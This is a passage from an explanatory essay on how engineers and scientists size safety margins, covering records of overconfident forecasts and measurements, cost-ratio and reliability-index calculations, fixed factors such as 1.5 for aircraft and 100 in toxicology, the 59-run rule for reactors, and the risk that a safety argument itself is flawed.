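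The officials had compared the limit with the damage they saw last time rather than with a forecast. The erosion varied from flight to flight and nobody knew why, so they had no reason to expect it to be about as deep the next time.

Engineers had a formula for the erosion, but Feynman pointed out that they had got it by fitting a curve to scattered data. Some measured erosion was twice what the curve predicted. The strength of the gas jet depended on holes in the putty that protected the joint, which nobody could predict. Gas had also blown past some rings that had hardly eroded. On the morning of the launch, the cold had made the rubber too stiff to spring back and close the joint, a danger that the depth of erosion did not measure.

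The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last one also reassured officials. Like the six Castle shots, those flights were too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 12%.

### Records that include the successes

Vajont, TGN1412 and Challenger are well known because they failed. Reservoirs that never had a landslide and first doses that caused no harm are rarely written about. The three failures therefore show how a safety margin can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often margins fail. That would require a large set of forecasts selected without looking at how they turned out.

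Physics has some of the best records of this kind. A physicist who measures a constant, such as the speed of light, also publishes a standard error, an estimate of how far off the result is likely to be. Decades later, better instruments give a value close enough to the truth to check that estimate. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, counted how often the later value fell outside a range that should have contained it 98% of the time. This share, which they called the surprise index, should have been 2%, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that Henrion and Fischhoff found values between about 10 and 40%.

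Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard errors because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. This systematic error pushed every result the same way, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed it. Agreement between laboratories can be misleading too. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. Physicists may look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value, and stop looking once it agrees.

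The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter extended this work to other fields. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), he paired 340 old measurements from particle and nuclear physics with newer ones that were at least four times as precise. He then divided the difference between the two values in each pair by the old standard error. In 1961, for example, the recommended value for the mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV, with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 the value was 0.510999, so the old one was off by 3.3 standard errors.

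Between 15 and 30% of the old values, depending on the type of measurement, were wrong by more than two standard errors. If the errors had followed a normal curve, the share would have been about 5%. About 5% were wrong by more than four standard errors, some 700 times as many as expected under a normal curve.

Laboratories had measured uranium in the soil around a former weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio, and lawyers asked for about 200 of the measurements to be repeated for a court case. The errors were distributed much like those in nuclear physics. In *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, Shlyakhter says one cause was that the original analysts had overlooked the uncertainty in how much uranium their chemical process extracted from the soil.

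Physicists do not seem to have become better at judging their own errors, at least when measuring the neutron's lifetime. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found that successive measurements came closer to the modern value, but their standard errors also shrank. Relative to their claimed precision, the later measurements were no more accurate than the earlier ones.

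*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) has the largest of these records, comparing 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics, chemistry and toxicology. The normal curve predicts disagreements of more than five standard errors in less than one in a million comparisons, but in the worst fields they occurred in several per cent, up to 100,000 times as often as predicted. Particle physicists had already seen later experiments fail to confirm discoveries. They now usually announce a discovery only when the result is five standard errors from what existing theory predicts, a threshold that would hardly need to be so strict if the normal curve were reliable.

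### Forecasts of energy and population

Forecasts did much worse than measurements. Shlyakhter examined the United Nations' population projections for 1985, made in the early 1970s, and US government projections of energy use in 1990. Each projection had a low, a middle and a high value. He assumed the forecasters intended the range from low to high to contain the outcome 68% of the time, which makes half the range equivalent to one standard error.

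The curve he fitted to the results implies that about 70% of outcomes fell outside the range between the low and high values, when 32% should have. Nearly half were more than two standard errors from the middle value. Energy forecasts made in 1987 for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were narrower, so outcomes were about as likely to fall far outside them.

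These figures leave out the worst errors. Shlyakhter dropped 31 of 164 countries from the population data because their errors were extreme, in some cases due to unexpected migration. He also dropped the 144 of 544 energy forecasts that were wrong by more than 100 of his standard errors. With those forecasts included, about half of the energy outcomes were more than three standard errors from the forecast values.

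That quarter of the energy forecasts need not have been absurd, because even a modest miss is many times the width of the range when the low and high values are nearly the same. The forecasters had also produced those values by running their model with different rates of economic growth, and had not said how likely the outcome was to fall between them. Some of the overconfidence may therefore have come from readers who assumed the scenarios covered everything that could happen. Whether the forecasters or their readers were overconfident, a planner who sets a safety margin from the published range will be wrong.

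People who state ranges from their own judgement also make them too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter summarise studies in which experts and members of the public gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer. Typically, 20 to 45% of the true answers fell outside those ranges.

| Record | Sample | Expected misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henrion and Fischhoff | Physical constants | 2% | 10–40% |
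| Shlyakhter, measurements | 340 pairs in particle and nuclear physics | 5% | 15–30% |
| Shlyakhter, projections | 133 countries and about 400 energy forecasts | 5% | Nearly half (from his fitted curve) |
| Bailey | 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities | Less than 0.0001% | Up to about 6% |
| Studies of stated ranges, in Hammitt and Shlyakhter | Experts and members of the public | 2% | 20–45% |

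The rows use ranges of different widths, so the last column does not rank the fields. (The article and the chapter also disagree about how many countries Shlyakhter kept, with 114 in one and 133 in the other.)

Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters and doctors estimating whether patients will survive as groups that judge their uncertainty well. Weather forecasters' stated chances of rain match how often it rains. They make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Industrial hygienists, who estimate workers' exposure to chemicals, were reasonably accurate about average and high exposures but overestimated the typical exposure. Financial analysts considerably overestimated how fast company earnings would grow.

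It is less clear that people can learn to give wider ranges when asked. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, one reader summarizes the research as finding that no mathematical correction works consistently, but that some psychological techniques might help a lot. One is to give people a range and ask how likely it is to contain the answer, instead of asking them for one.

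### What happens to a margin of three standard errors

If outcomes follow a normal curve, only about 0.3% of them fall more than three standard errors from the forecast in either direction. A planner might therefore reasonably consider a margin of three standard errors between the forecast and the limit safe enough.

Shlyakhter explains the extra misses by assuming that forecasters are right on average but misjudge their precision. The true spread of their errors is some multiple of the spread they state, and the multiple varies from one forecast to another. Suppose that half of forecasters state their spread correctly and the true spread for the other half is three times what they state. In the first group, 0.3% of outcomes are more than three stated standard errors from the forecast. In the second group, three stated standard errors equal only one true standard error, so 32% of outcomes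 are that far away. The average is 16%, almost all of it from the overconfident half.

Shlyakhter allowed the multiple to take any value from 1 upwards and used a number called *u* to describe how far above 1 it tends to go. If *u* is zero, everyone states their spread correctly and the errors follow the normal curve. For larger values of *u*, the chance of a large error falls roughly exponentially, which is much slower than on the normal curve. When *u* is at least 1 and *x* is at least 3, he gives this approximation:

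chance of an error larger than *x* standard errors ≈ e^(−*x* / (0.7*u* + 0.6))

The best fit was a *u* of about 1 for physical and environmental measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections. The table compares these values with the normal curve and the simplest exponential curve, e^(−*x*).

| How errors are distributed | Chance of an error above 3 standard errors | Standard errors needed to bring the chance down to 0.3% |
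|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0.3% | 3 |
| Simple exponential | 5% | 6 |
| *u* = 1 (measurements) | 10% | 7 to 8 |
| *u* = 3 (projections) | 33% | 16 |

These figures count errors in both directions. A bridge is in danger only if the load is higher than expected, so if high and low errors are equally common, the chances in the middle column should be halved.

At the Kori 3 reactor, the margin for a small pipe break was 3.3 standard deviations, which means a one in 1,900 chance of exceeding the limit if errors follow a normal curve. If the engineers had understated their uncertainty as much as physicists do, the chance would be about one in 25. Nobody has shown that they did, and reactor calculations are often deliberately cautious. But the one in 1,900 figure depends on the stated spread of 75 to 100 degrees being right, and an error in that spread would matter far more than an error of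 a few degrees in the forecast.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that overconfidence can also lead forecasters to undervalue further testing, because they see little use in a test for a surprise they think is nearly impossible. This holds when the harm from each option rises in proportion to the uncertain quantity, as it roughly does for many toxic substances, but for some other decisions greater uncertainty makes a test less useful. Where it holds, an overconfident forecaster may both set too small a safety margin and skip the test that would have revealed the mistake.

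### Do these records apply to a one-off hazardous test?

Shlyakhter thought past forecasts could be used with care. His method is to find past forecasts similar to the new one, work out their *u*, and widen the new forecast's range to match. He admitted that the available records are usually only partly relevant, and that knowing how one situation was misunderstood cannot prevent people from misunderstanding a very different one.

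Shlyakhter's own example was sea-level rise. If its errors followed a normal curve, a 1989 forecast implied a chance of about one in 190,000 that the sea would rise more than 150 centimetres by 2050. No record of past sea-level forecasts existed, so Shlyakhter borrowed the *u* of 1 from physics, which he regarded as a low estimate. This raised the chance to 1.8%, 3,400 times as high. He thought policy should be based on the higher figure. Borrowing a record is better than assuming there will be no surprises, but almost all of the 1.8% comes from measurements of things like the neutron rather than evidence about the sea.

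The best argument for borrowing error estimates from other fields is that the results are similar across them. Particle masses and uranium in soil have little in common, yet the people who measured them underestimated their errors by similar amounts, which suggests a common habit of thought. Weather forecasters seem to stay accurate because they make many forecasts of similar events. Designers of hazardous tests may make only a few forecasts in a career, and each new device or drug differs from the last. Forecasts of what a new AI model will be able to do have the same problem.

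The yields in the Castle tests fit this pattern, though five forecasts are limited evidence. If half of the designers' stated range counts as one standard error, Bravo's yield was 4.5 standard errors above its forecast and Romeo's was 2.3. An error as large as Bravo's would happen about seven times in a million on a normal curve, 3% of the time with a *u* of 1, and 19% of the time with a *u* of 3.

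The records may also exaggerate the danger. A physicist's standard error is meant to be an honest estimate, but a safety engineer may have made a forecast pessimistic on purpose, and widening its range would then count the same caution twice. An exponential curve also gives some probability to any outcome, however large, even if it is physically impossible. A bomb, for example, cannot release more energy than its fuel contains. Shlyakhter suggested cutting off the curve where outside evidence rules out the result, though he noted that such evidence is often vague.

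More seriously, the records leave out the type of error that did the most harm in the cases above. Shlyakhter excluded measurements that were wrong by more than ten standard errors, to remove outright blunders. He also dropped countries with unexpected migration, which he described as cases where the forecasters had used the wrong model. The same description fits the landslide tests at Vajont, which assumed the mountain would fall in pieces, and the monkey tests of TGN1412, which used animals whose cells could not react. A *u* of 1 is therefore probably too low for a new kind of hazardous test. Even a *u* of 3 allows only for errors like those Shlyakhter kept, and would not have protected Longarone, where the forecast for the water going over the dam was too low by a factor of 1,500.

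## How can the size of a margin be calculated?

A planner can estimate the width of a forecast's range from records of past errors, but must still decide how far into that range the margin should reach. One way to decide is to compare the cost of too much margin with the cost of too little. The road bridge's 1% chance of an overload was calculated this way, with too little margin costing 99 times as much as too much.

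### When another tonne stops paying

Call the bridge's strength *m*, and let *p* be the exceedance probability, the chance that the load goes above *m*. Each tonne of strength that turns out to be unnecessary costs *a*, and each tonne of shortfall costs *b*. Now suppose the engineer adds one more tonne. With probability 1 − *p* the load stays below *m*, and the extra tonne wastes *a*. With probability *p* the load goes above *m*, and the extra tonne saves *b*. It is worth adding as long as *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*. Each addition makes *p* smaller, so the expected saving shrinks until the two sides are equal, at

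*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 99, *p* is one in a hundred, so the engineer should build for the 99th percentile of the load. If both kinds of error cost the same, *p* is one half and the engineer should build for the median. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to buy. Once the costs have set the percentile, its value in tonnes depends on the uncertainty in the forecast.

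The loss is the same whether a bridge collapses under 31 tonnes or 40, but under the rule a shortfall of two tonnes is twice as bad as a shortfall of one. If every overload instead causes the same loss, *L*, and each tonne of strength costs *c*, an extra tonne helps only when the load falls between the old strength and the new one. The engineer should stop adding strength when the chance of that has fallen to *c*/*L*.

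The best exceedance probability then depends on how quickly the tail of the curve falls as well as on the costs. Suppose yearly loads follow a bell curve with an average of 10 tonnes and a standard deviation of 4 tonnes, and costs are counted over a single year. If a collapse costs 10,000 times as much as a tonne of strength, the best strength is about 25 tonnes. If it costs 100,000 times as much, the best strength is about 27 tonnes. Making the loss ten times larger adds only about two tonnes because loads that high are already so rare on a bell curve.

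When the forecast is very uncertain, the fixed-loss calculation can give the strange result of a zero margin. This happens when the possible loads are spread so widely that each extra tonne of strength has less than a *c*/*L* chance of preventing failure, and so costs more than the expected loss it avoids. The sensible question is then whether to open the bridge, but the calculation assumes that it will be opened.

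### Turning a percentile into a factor

Many forecasts are wrong by a multiple rather than by a fixed amount, and the lognormal curve is a common way to describe such errors. If the typical spread is a factor of 2, about two-thirds of outcomes fall between half the forecast and twice the forecast. The 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so it is 2 to the power 2.33, or about 5, times the forecast. If the typical spread is a factor of 3, it is 3 to the power 2.33, or about 13, times the forecast.

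If errors follow a power law, large errors are much more common. With an exponent of 1, the chance that the outcome exceeds *k* times the forecast is proportional to 1/*k*, so cutting the risk to a tenth takes a margin ten times as large. The table assumes that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below the forecast.

| Accepted chance of exceedance | Lognormal, spread of 2 | Lognormal, spread of 3 | Power law, exponent 1 |
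|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 13 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.5 | 30 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 60 | 5,000 |

The columns differ by a factor of three at the top and nearly 400 at the bottom. A planner who wants a 1 in 10,000 chance therefore needs to know the shape of the tail much more precisely than one who accepts 1 in 20. The margin also depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 2, cutting the risk tenfold requires a margin only about 3.2 times as large. Estimating the exponent requires many very large errors, and most records contain few.

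At Vajont, the water that went over the dam was 1,500 times the forecast. The chance of an error that large is about one in 70 billion on the lognormal curve with a spread of 3, and one in 3,000 on the power law.

A power law with an exponent of 1 also has no finite average, so the expected shortfall is infinite no matter how strong the bridge is, unless something physical caps the load. Without such a cap, the cost-ratio rule still gives a percentile to build for, because it only considers the effect of adding one more tonne of capacity, but the total expected cost is infinite for every design.

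### One safety factor, two very different bridges

These calculations treat the bridge's strength as a known number. When the strength is also uncertain, as with the weak steel, bridges with the same safety factor can have very different risks of failure.

Suppose two bridges each have an average strength of 30 tonnes and face an average load of 10 tonnes, which gives both a safety factor of 3. The standard deviations of strength and load are 3 tonnes and 1 tonne for the first bridge, and 9 tonnes and 3 tonnes for the second. A bridge fails when its load is greater than its strength, so its margin is the strength minus the load, which averages 20 tonnes for both bridges. If strength and load vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. That is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 tonnes, for the first bridge and √(9² + 3²),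 or about 9.5 tonnes, for the second.

Dividing the average difference by its standard deviation gives the reliability index:

reliability index = (average strength − average load) / √(strength SD² + load SD²)

The reliability index is 6.3 for the first bridge and 2.1 for the second. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the first bridge has about a 1 in 8 billion chance of failing and the second has about a 1.8% chance. The margins at the Kori 3 reactor, measured in standard deviations, were also reliability indexes, but the limit there was a fixed temperature.

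Engineers can also use the index to find the safety factor they need. Suppose the target is a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and the strength and load each have a standard deviation equal to the same percentage of their average. If the standard deviations are 10%, a factor of 1.75 is enough. At 20%, the bridge needs a factor of 4.2. At 30%, no factor is large enough, because adding strength also adds uncertainty about the strength. This is partly an artefact of the normal curve, which gives a few bridges negative strength. Still, it suggests that an engineer with very uncertain materials may do better to test them than to add more.

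### Half as much again

Most engineers apply a rule with a set number instead of calculating a margin from scratch. The best-known rule is probably the safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft.

Aircraft engineers forecast the heaviest load an aircraft will meet in service, which they call the limit load. The structure must carry this load without harmful permanent bending. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires engineers to multiply the limit load by 1.5, and the structure must carry the result without breaking. The current online edition, the eCFR, still lists this rule.

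Nobody derived the 1.5 factor of safety for aircraft from statistics. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, explains that designers in the 1920s assumed a factor of about 2, based on the manoeuvres pilots usually made. But in a 1924 test, James Doolittle pulled up sharply and reached a load of 7.8 times the force of gravity in an aircraft with a design strength of 8.5, leaving an actual margin of about 9%.

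Around 1930, test pilots measured loads on an aircraft's tail that were about two-thirds of the design load. One report assumed that the safety factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads should be higher. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and took the same measurements as support for it. By then pilots were regularly flying at up to two-thirds of the design load without damaging their aircraft, and in March 1934 the Army Air Corps formally required a factor of 1.5. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification two years later, said the number began as "an opinion" about normal service flying.

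Aircraft built to the rule, with a safety factor of 1.5, have flown for some 90 years and have very rarely broken up in the air. This is good evidence that 1.5 is enough for aircraft designed, inspected and flown as they are now, but much weaker evidence that it is enough for a different kind of machine.

Engineers disagree about what the factor of safety is for. When a senior Air Corps engineer considered reducing it in 1939, a colleague defended it as cover for uncertainties that included metal fatigue and inaccurate stress calculations. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, say it allows for loads above the expected maximum, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, weak materials or badly made parts, and they regard it as luck if the spare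 strength saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole.

The extra metal will help whatever causes the overload. But Zipay and colleagues have good reason to be strict, because an engineer who relies on the 50% margin to cover a doubtful calculation no longer has it for a storm.

Reducing an aircraft's safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 is estimated to cut its structural weight by about 4%, and reducing it to 1.25 by about 10%. A simple model illustrates the effect on risk. It assumes that loads follow a normal curve centred on zero and that every airframe is exactly as strong as the rule requires. If the heaviest expected load is three standard deviations from zero, the chance that a given load breaks the aircraft is about one in 290,000 with a factor of 1.5, one in 75,000 with 1.4 and one in 11,000 with 1.25, which makes failure 26 times as likely with 1.25 as with 1.5.

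A safety factor can stay in use after the conditions attached to it are dropped. Engineers chose the spacecraft factor of 1.4 for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, and meant it to be used only with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 without the second factor. They also added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to reduce the loads, so the smaller margin did not necessarily make the spacecraft less safe.

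### Ten times ten

The toxicologists' rule of dividing the highest dose that is harmless to animals by 100 goes back to a 1954 paper by Lehman and Fitzhugh, according to Hattis (1999).

Toxicologists now often explain the safety factor of 100 as 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people. But Dourson and Stara (1983) found that earlier writers had given somewhat different reasons for it, including the difficulty of estimating how much of a chemical people take in and the possibility that chemicals in food strengthen each other's effects. The two factors of 10 came later, so the explanation was partly fitted to a number already in use.

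*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) challenges the common assumption that each factor of ten covers the worst case and that multiplying them therefore gives a very cautious margin. Comparisons of 184 substances in mice, rats and dogs suggest that a factor of 100 is large enough in about 79% of cases when the starting dose comes from mice, and in about 88% when it comes from rats. Another analysis concluded that extrapolating from an ordinary laboratory animal to a human requires a factor of 65, rather than 10, to cover 95% of substances.

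By the cost-ratio rule, stopping at the 79th percentile is right only if a unit of harm is about four times as bad as a unit of needless restriction. That ratio seems far too low for poisoning. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because many people take in much less than the permitted dose. Neither factor of ten helps when the test animals cannot have the reaction at all, as with the monkeys that received TGN1412.

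### Fifty-nine runs

Reactor engineers must show that the fuel tubes would stay below their 1,200°C limit if the cooling water drained away. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes the standard they must meet, called the 95/95 rule. They must have at least 95% statistical confidence that the temperature would stay under the limit with a probability of at least 95%.

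The usual way to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of a simulation's possible results are below 1,200°C is to check the hottest of 59 random runs. Let *T* be the true 95th percentile of the results. Each run has a 95% chance of coming out below *T*, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. There is therefore a 95.1% chance that the hottest run is above *T*. If that run stays below 1,200°C, the design passes. With 58 runs the confidence would be 94.9%, just short of the required 95%.

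The argument works for any shape of curve, which is very useful when the shape is unknown. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* explains that one older method replaced the slow simulation with a simpler substitute, but needed more runs as the number of uncertain inputs grew. Another, full random sampling, needed too many runs to be practical. The 59-run method needs the same number of runs however many inputs are uncertain. According to Westinghouse (2024), dozens of operating reactors now use its own best-estimate method in their licensing.

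Wilks' method doesn't use the shape of the curve, so its estimate is often too high. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested it on a normal curve, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The method's estimate was 2.313, about 41% too far out. Engineers can reduce the overestimate by doing 93 runs and taking the second-highest result, which gives the same confidence. But they must fix the number of runs in advance, because repeating batches of 59 until one passes no longer gives that confidence.

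The mathematics doesn't determine that 95% is the right level. The 5% chance of overheating applies only if the cooling water drains away. A 5% chance every year would be intolerable, but if the water drained away once in 10,000 years (an invented figure), the risk of overheating would be one in 200,000 each year. Stricter levels require many more runs. Covering 99% of results with the same confidence takes 299 runs, and covering 99.9% takes 2,995.

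### Dividing the margin by the doubt

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its weapons laboratories can no longer set off a bomb to learn whether an ageing design still works. According to the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, the laboratories began developing a shared method in 2001 called the quantification of margins and uncertainties. The agency in charge of the weapons has since adopted it as its main way of assessing them.

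The laboratories identify quantities that must stay within a certain range for the weapon to work. Eardley (2005), who led a review of the method by the government's JASON advisers, calls these ranges gates. The margin, *M*, is the distance between the best estimate and the edge of the gate, and *U* is the uncertainty. Suppose one stage of a weapon must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the next stage, and the laboratory expects 8, give or take 1.5. Then *M* is 3, *U* is 1.5 and the ratio *M*/*U* is 2. The arithmetic is the same when the danger is a result that is too high rather than too low.

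The ratio is a reliability index if *U* is one standard deviation, but the same ratio means a different risk if *U* is defined differently. For a normal distribution, a ratio of 1 means a 16% chance of failure when *U* is one standard deviation, 2.3% when it is two and 0.13% when it is three. Two laboratories using different definitions of *U* could therefore report the same ratio for weapons with very different chances of failing.

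*Use of the QMU Methodology*, a review by the National Academies, found the framework sound and valuable. It also listed the doubts that had led Congress to ask for a closer look, including the role of expert judgement, the difficulty of quantifying uncertainties in complex systems, and the uneven quality of test data. All three affect *U*. Even if the margin comes from a good simulation, a laboratory that underestimates *U* by a factor of 2 will report a ratio twice as high as it should.

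### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

The two bridges with a safety factor of 3 are a good argument for giving up safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a 1962 civil engineering paper, makes the argument more generally. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio does too, and a single value such as 3 is only the middle of its distribution. The paper concludes that engineers should measure safety by the probability of failure instead.

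Probabilities also help in choosing between precautions. Doorn and Hansson consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure achieves. If a road authority knows only that its bridge has a safety factor of 3, it can't tell whether to spend money on thicker steel or on a scale for turning away heavy lorries. It can compare the two if it can estimate how much each would reduce the chance of collapse.

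The case for keeping safety factors is that calculated probabilities of failure are often not believable. Doorn and Hansson say that in most applications uncertainty prevents the analysis from giving an objective probability of failure. For example, nobody has observed 8 billion bridges like the stronger one, so its one in 8 billion chance of failure depends on the normal curve being right far beyond any measurement. The figure also leaves out gross errors. If one design in 10,000 contains a mistake that brings the bridge down, the real chance of failure is at least one in 10,000, whether the calculation gives one in a million or one in 8 billion.

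Clausen and Cantwell defend safety factor rules as a method for reaching a decision rather than as a test of whether the decision is right. Engineers use such rules because they are simple and because the decision often cannot wait for better data. On this view, a factor of 1.5 can be a good rule even though 1.4 or 1.6 might have worked as well.

Engineers have combined safety factors with reliability calculations. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen) describes how the European building standards use "partial factors", which are separate safety factors for loads and strengths. The standards' writers can choose a target reliability index and work out which factors bring ordinary buildings close to it. Engineers then only have to multiply loads and divide strengths by these factors. *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load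 and Resistance Factor Approach* (Larsen and Raju) proposes something similar for aircraft and spacecraft.

Under the European aircraft rules in EASA's *K25.1 General* (2005), the safety factor that an aircraft must keep after a system such as the autopilot fails depends on how likely the failure is. Engineers multiply the hourly chance of the failure by the average number of hours the aircraft would fly in that state. A failure that happens once in 100,000 hours and lasts two hours on average gives a result of two in 100,000. If the failure is more common than once in 1,000 hours, the aircraft needs the full factor of 1.5. A smaller factor may be enough for rarer failures, because the structure is in danger only if the system fails and a heavy load follows.

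Even supporters of the probabilistic approach have kept other protections. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, thinks the approach should in principle be able to handle every kind of uncertainty, but notes that engineers also rely on quality assurance and robust designs. In 1978, Muller and Schmid expected that reliability methods would spread but that aircraft would continue to need some safety factor, and aircraft design still uses a factor of 1.5. Where good data exist for both load and strength, a probability should determine the factor, and engineers must then decide how much to add for what the data do not cover.

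### What a new technology lacks

Each of these methods needs information that the people responsible for a new technology may not have.

| Method | What it needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-ratio rule | Costs of spare margin and of shortfall, and the range of possible outcomes | The far end of the range, and an agreed price for the harm |
| Lognormal or power-law factor | The typical spread of error ratios and the shape of the tail | Past forecasts of similar things |
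| Reliability index | Average and spread of both load and strength | The spreads, and often the strength itself |
| Fixed factor, such as 1.5 or 100 | A starting load or dose, and long experience with the factor | The experience |
| 95/95 rule | A simulation that contains the right processes, and ranges for its inputs | A simulation that anyone has checked against reality |
| Margin divided by uncertainty | The edge of the gate, a best estimate and its uncertainty | A defensible figure for the uncertainty |

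A fixed factor is the easiest method to apply without the missing information, because it only requires multiplying by a number such as 1.5. It is also easy to borrow, as NASA did with 1.4, but a borrowed factor lacks the years of safe flying that justify the aircraft factor.

A planner with no record of past forecast errors can still work backwards from the largest affordable margin. Suppose that margin is a safety factor of 5 and the acceptable chance of exceedance is 1%. With lognormal errors, a factor of 5 is enough only if about two-thirds of such forecasts are within a factor of 2 of the actual outcome. The planner can then ask whether there is good reason to believe the forecasts are that accurate. This shows what the planner would have to assume for the affordable margin to be safe, but not how large the margin should be.

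A short record is of limited help in setting a margin because a single result can change the answer greatly. The five yield forecasts that the Castle designers made before Bravo had a typical spread of a factor of about 3.3, taking the middle of the range for Union. On a lognormal curve, the 99th percentile would then be about 16 times the forecast. Without Koon, the test that produced only a ninth of its expected yield, the typical spread falls to about 2.1 and the 99th percentile to about 6 times the forecast. A planner using this record would have to decide whether to count one failed bomb, and the safety factor would be 16 with it and 6 without it.

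## What if the theory behind the forecast is wrong?

A calculated chance of failure, such as the one in 8 billion for the stronger of the two bridges, is right only if the calculation is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines this problem for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. If a safety report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the chance that the report contains a serious mistake is almost certainly higher.

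Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only probability the report gives. The full risk is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and catastrophe happens anyway is then just under one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

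The same is true when experts call something impossible. That makes the first term zero, but the second is still one in a million.

The correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small and the stakes are very high. If the calculated risk is already 10%, adding one in a million makes no practical difference. Ord and colleagues think an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths is certainly worth studying, even though the same chance of a house fire isn't.

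### How often scientific arguments fail

Journals retract about one in 16,000 biomedical papers. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues also looked at simple arithmetic and concluded that a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per calculation is not unreasonable. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though a mistake could kill the patient. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

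Many of these mistakes would not change a conclusion. The errors in the two journals were mostly in rounding or copying. Retractions are a better guide to how often an argument is unsound, but biomedical papers may fail more or less often than safety reports in physics. One in a thousand is therefore a sensible guess for the chance that a safety argument is unsound, though nobody has measured it.

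An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. If each has a 99.9% chance of being good enough, given that the ones before it are, the whole argument has a 99.7% chance of being good enough. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Ord and colleagues class the lithium-7 error at Castle Bravo as a model failure, although the designers may have known about the process and misjudged its size.

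Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old by calculating how long it would have taken to cool. His estimate was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start nuclear fusion in it, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. If the reaction spread, it would burn the whole atmosphere. His Los Alamos colleague Emil Konopinski calculated that this would not happen. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reports that further calculations by Teller and Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, seemed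 to confirm Konopinski's result before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602.

Very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses it when fast electrons give off radiation, which escapes because the air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed a rate about as high as the size of the nuclei would allow. They were similarly pessimistic about the energy each reaction released.

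Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, about 1.6, somewhat above 100 billion degrees. The authors called the fall to this value the "only disquieting feature" of their results. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their point that electrons in a large enough volume of hot air would also lose energy by colliding with light. This would provide another safety factor.

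Aircraft engineers apply a safety factor of 1.5 to the heaviest load they expect. The physicists' factor of 1.6 is only slightly larger, but it is the margin that remained after they had exaggerated the danger.

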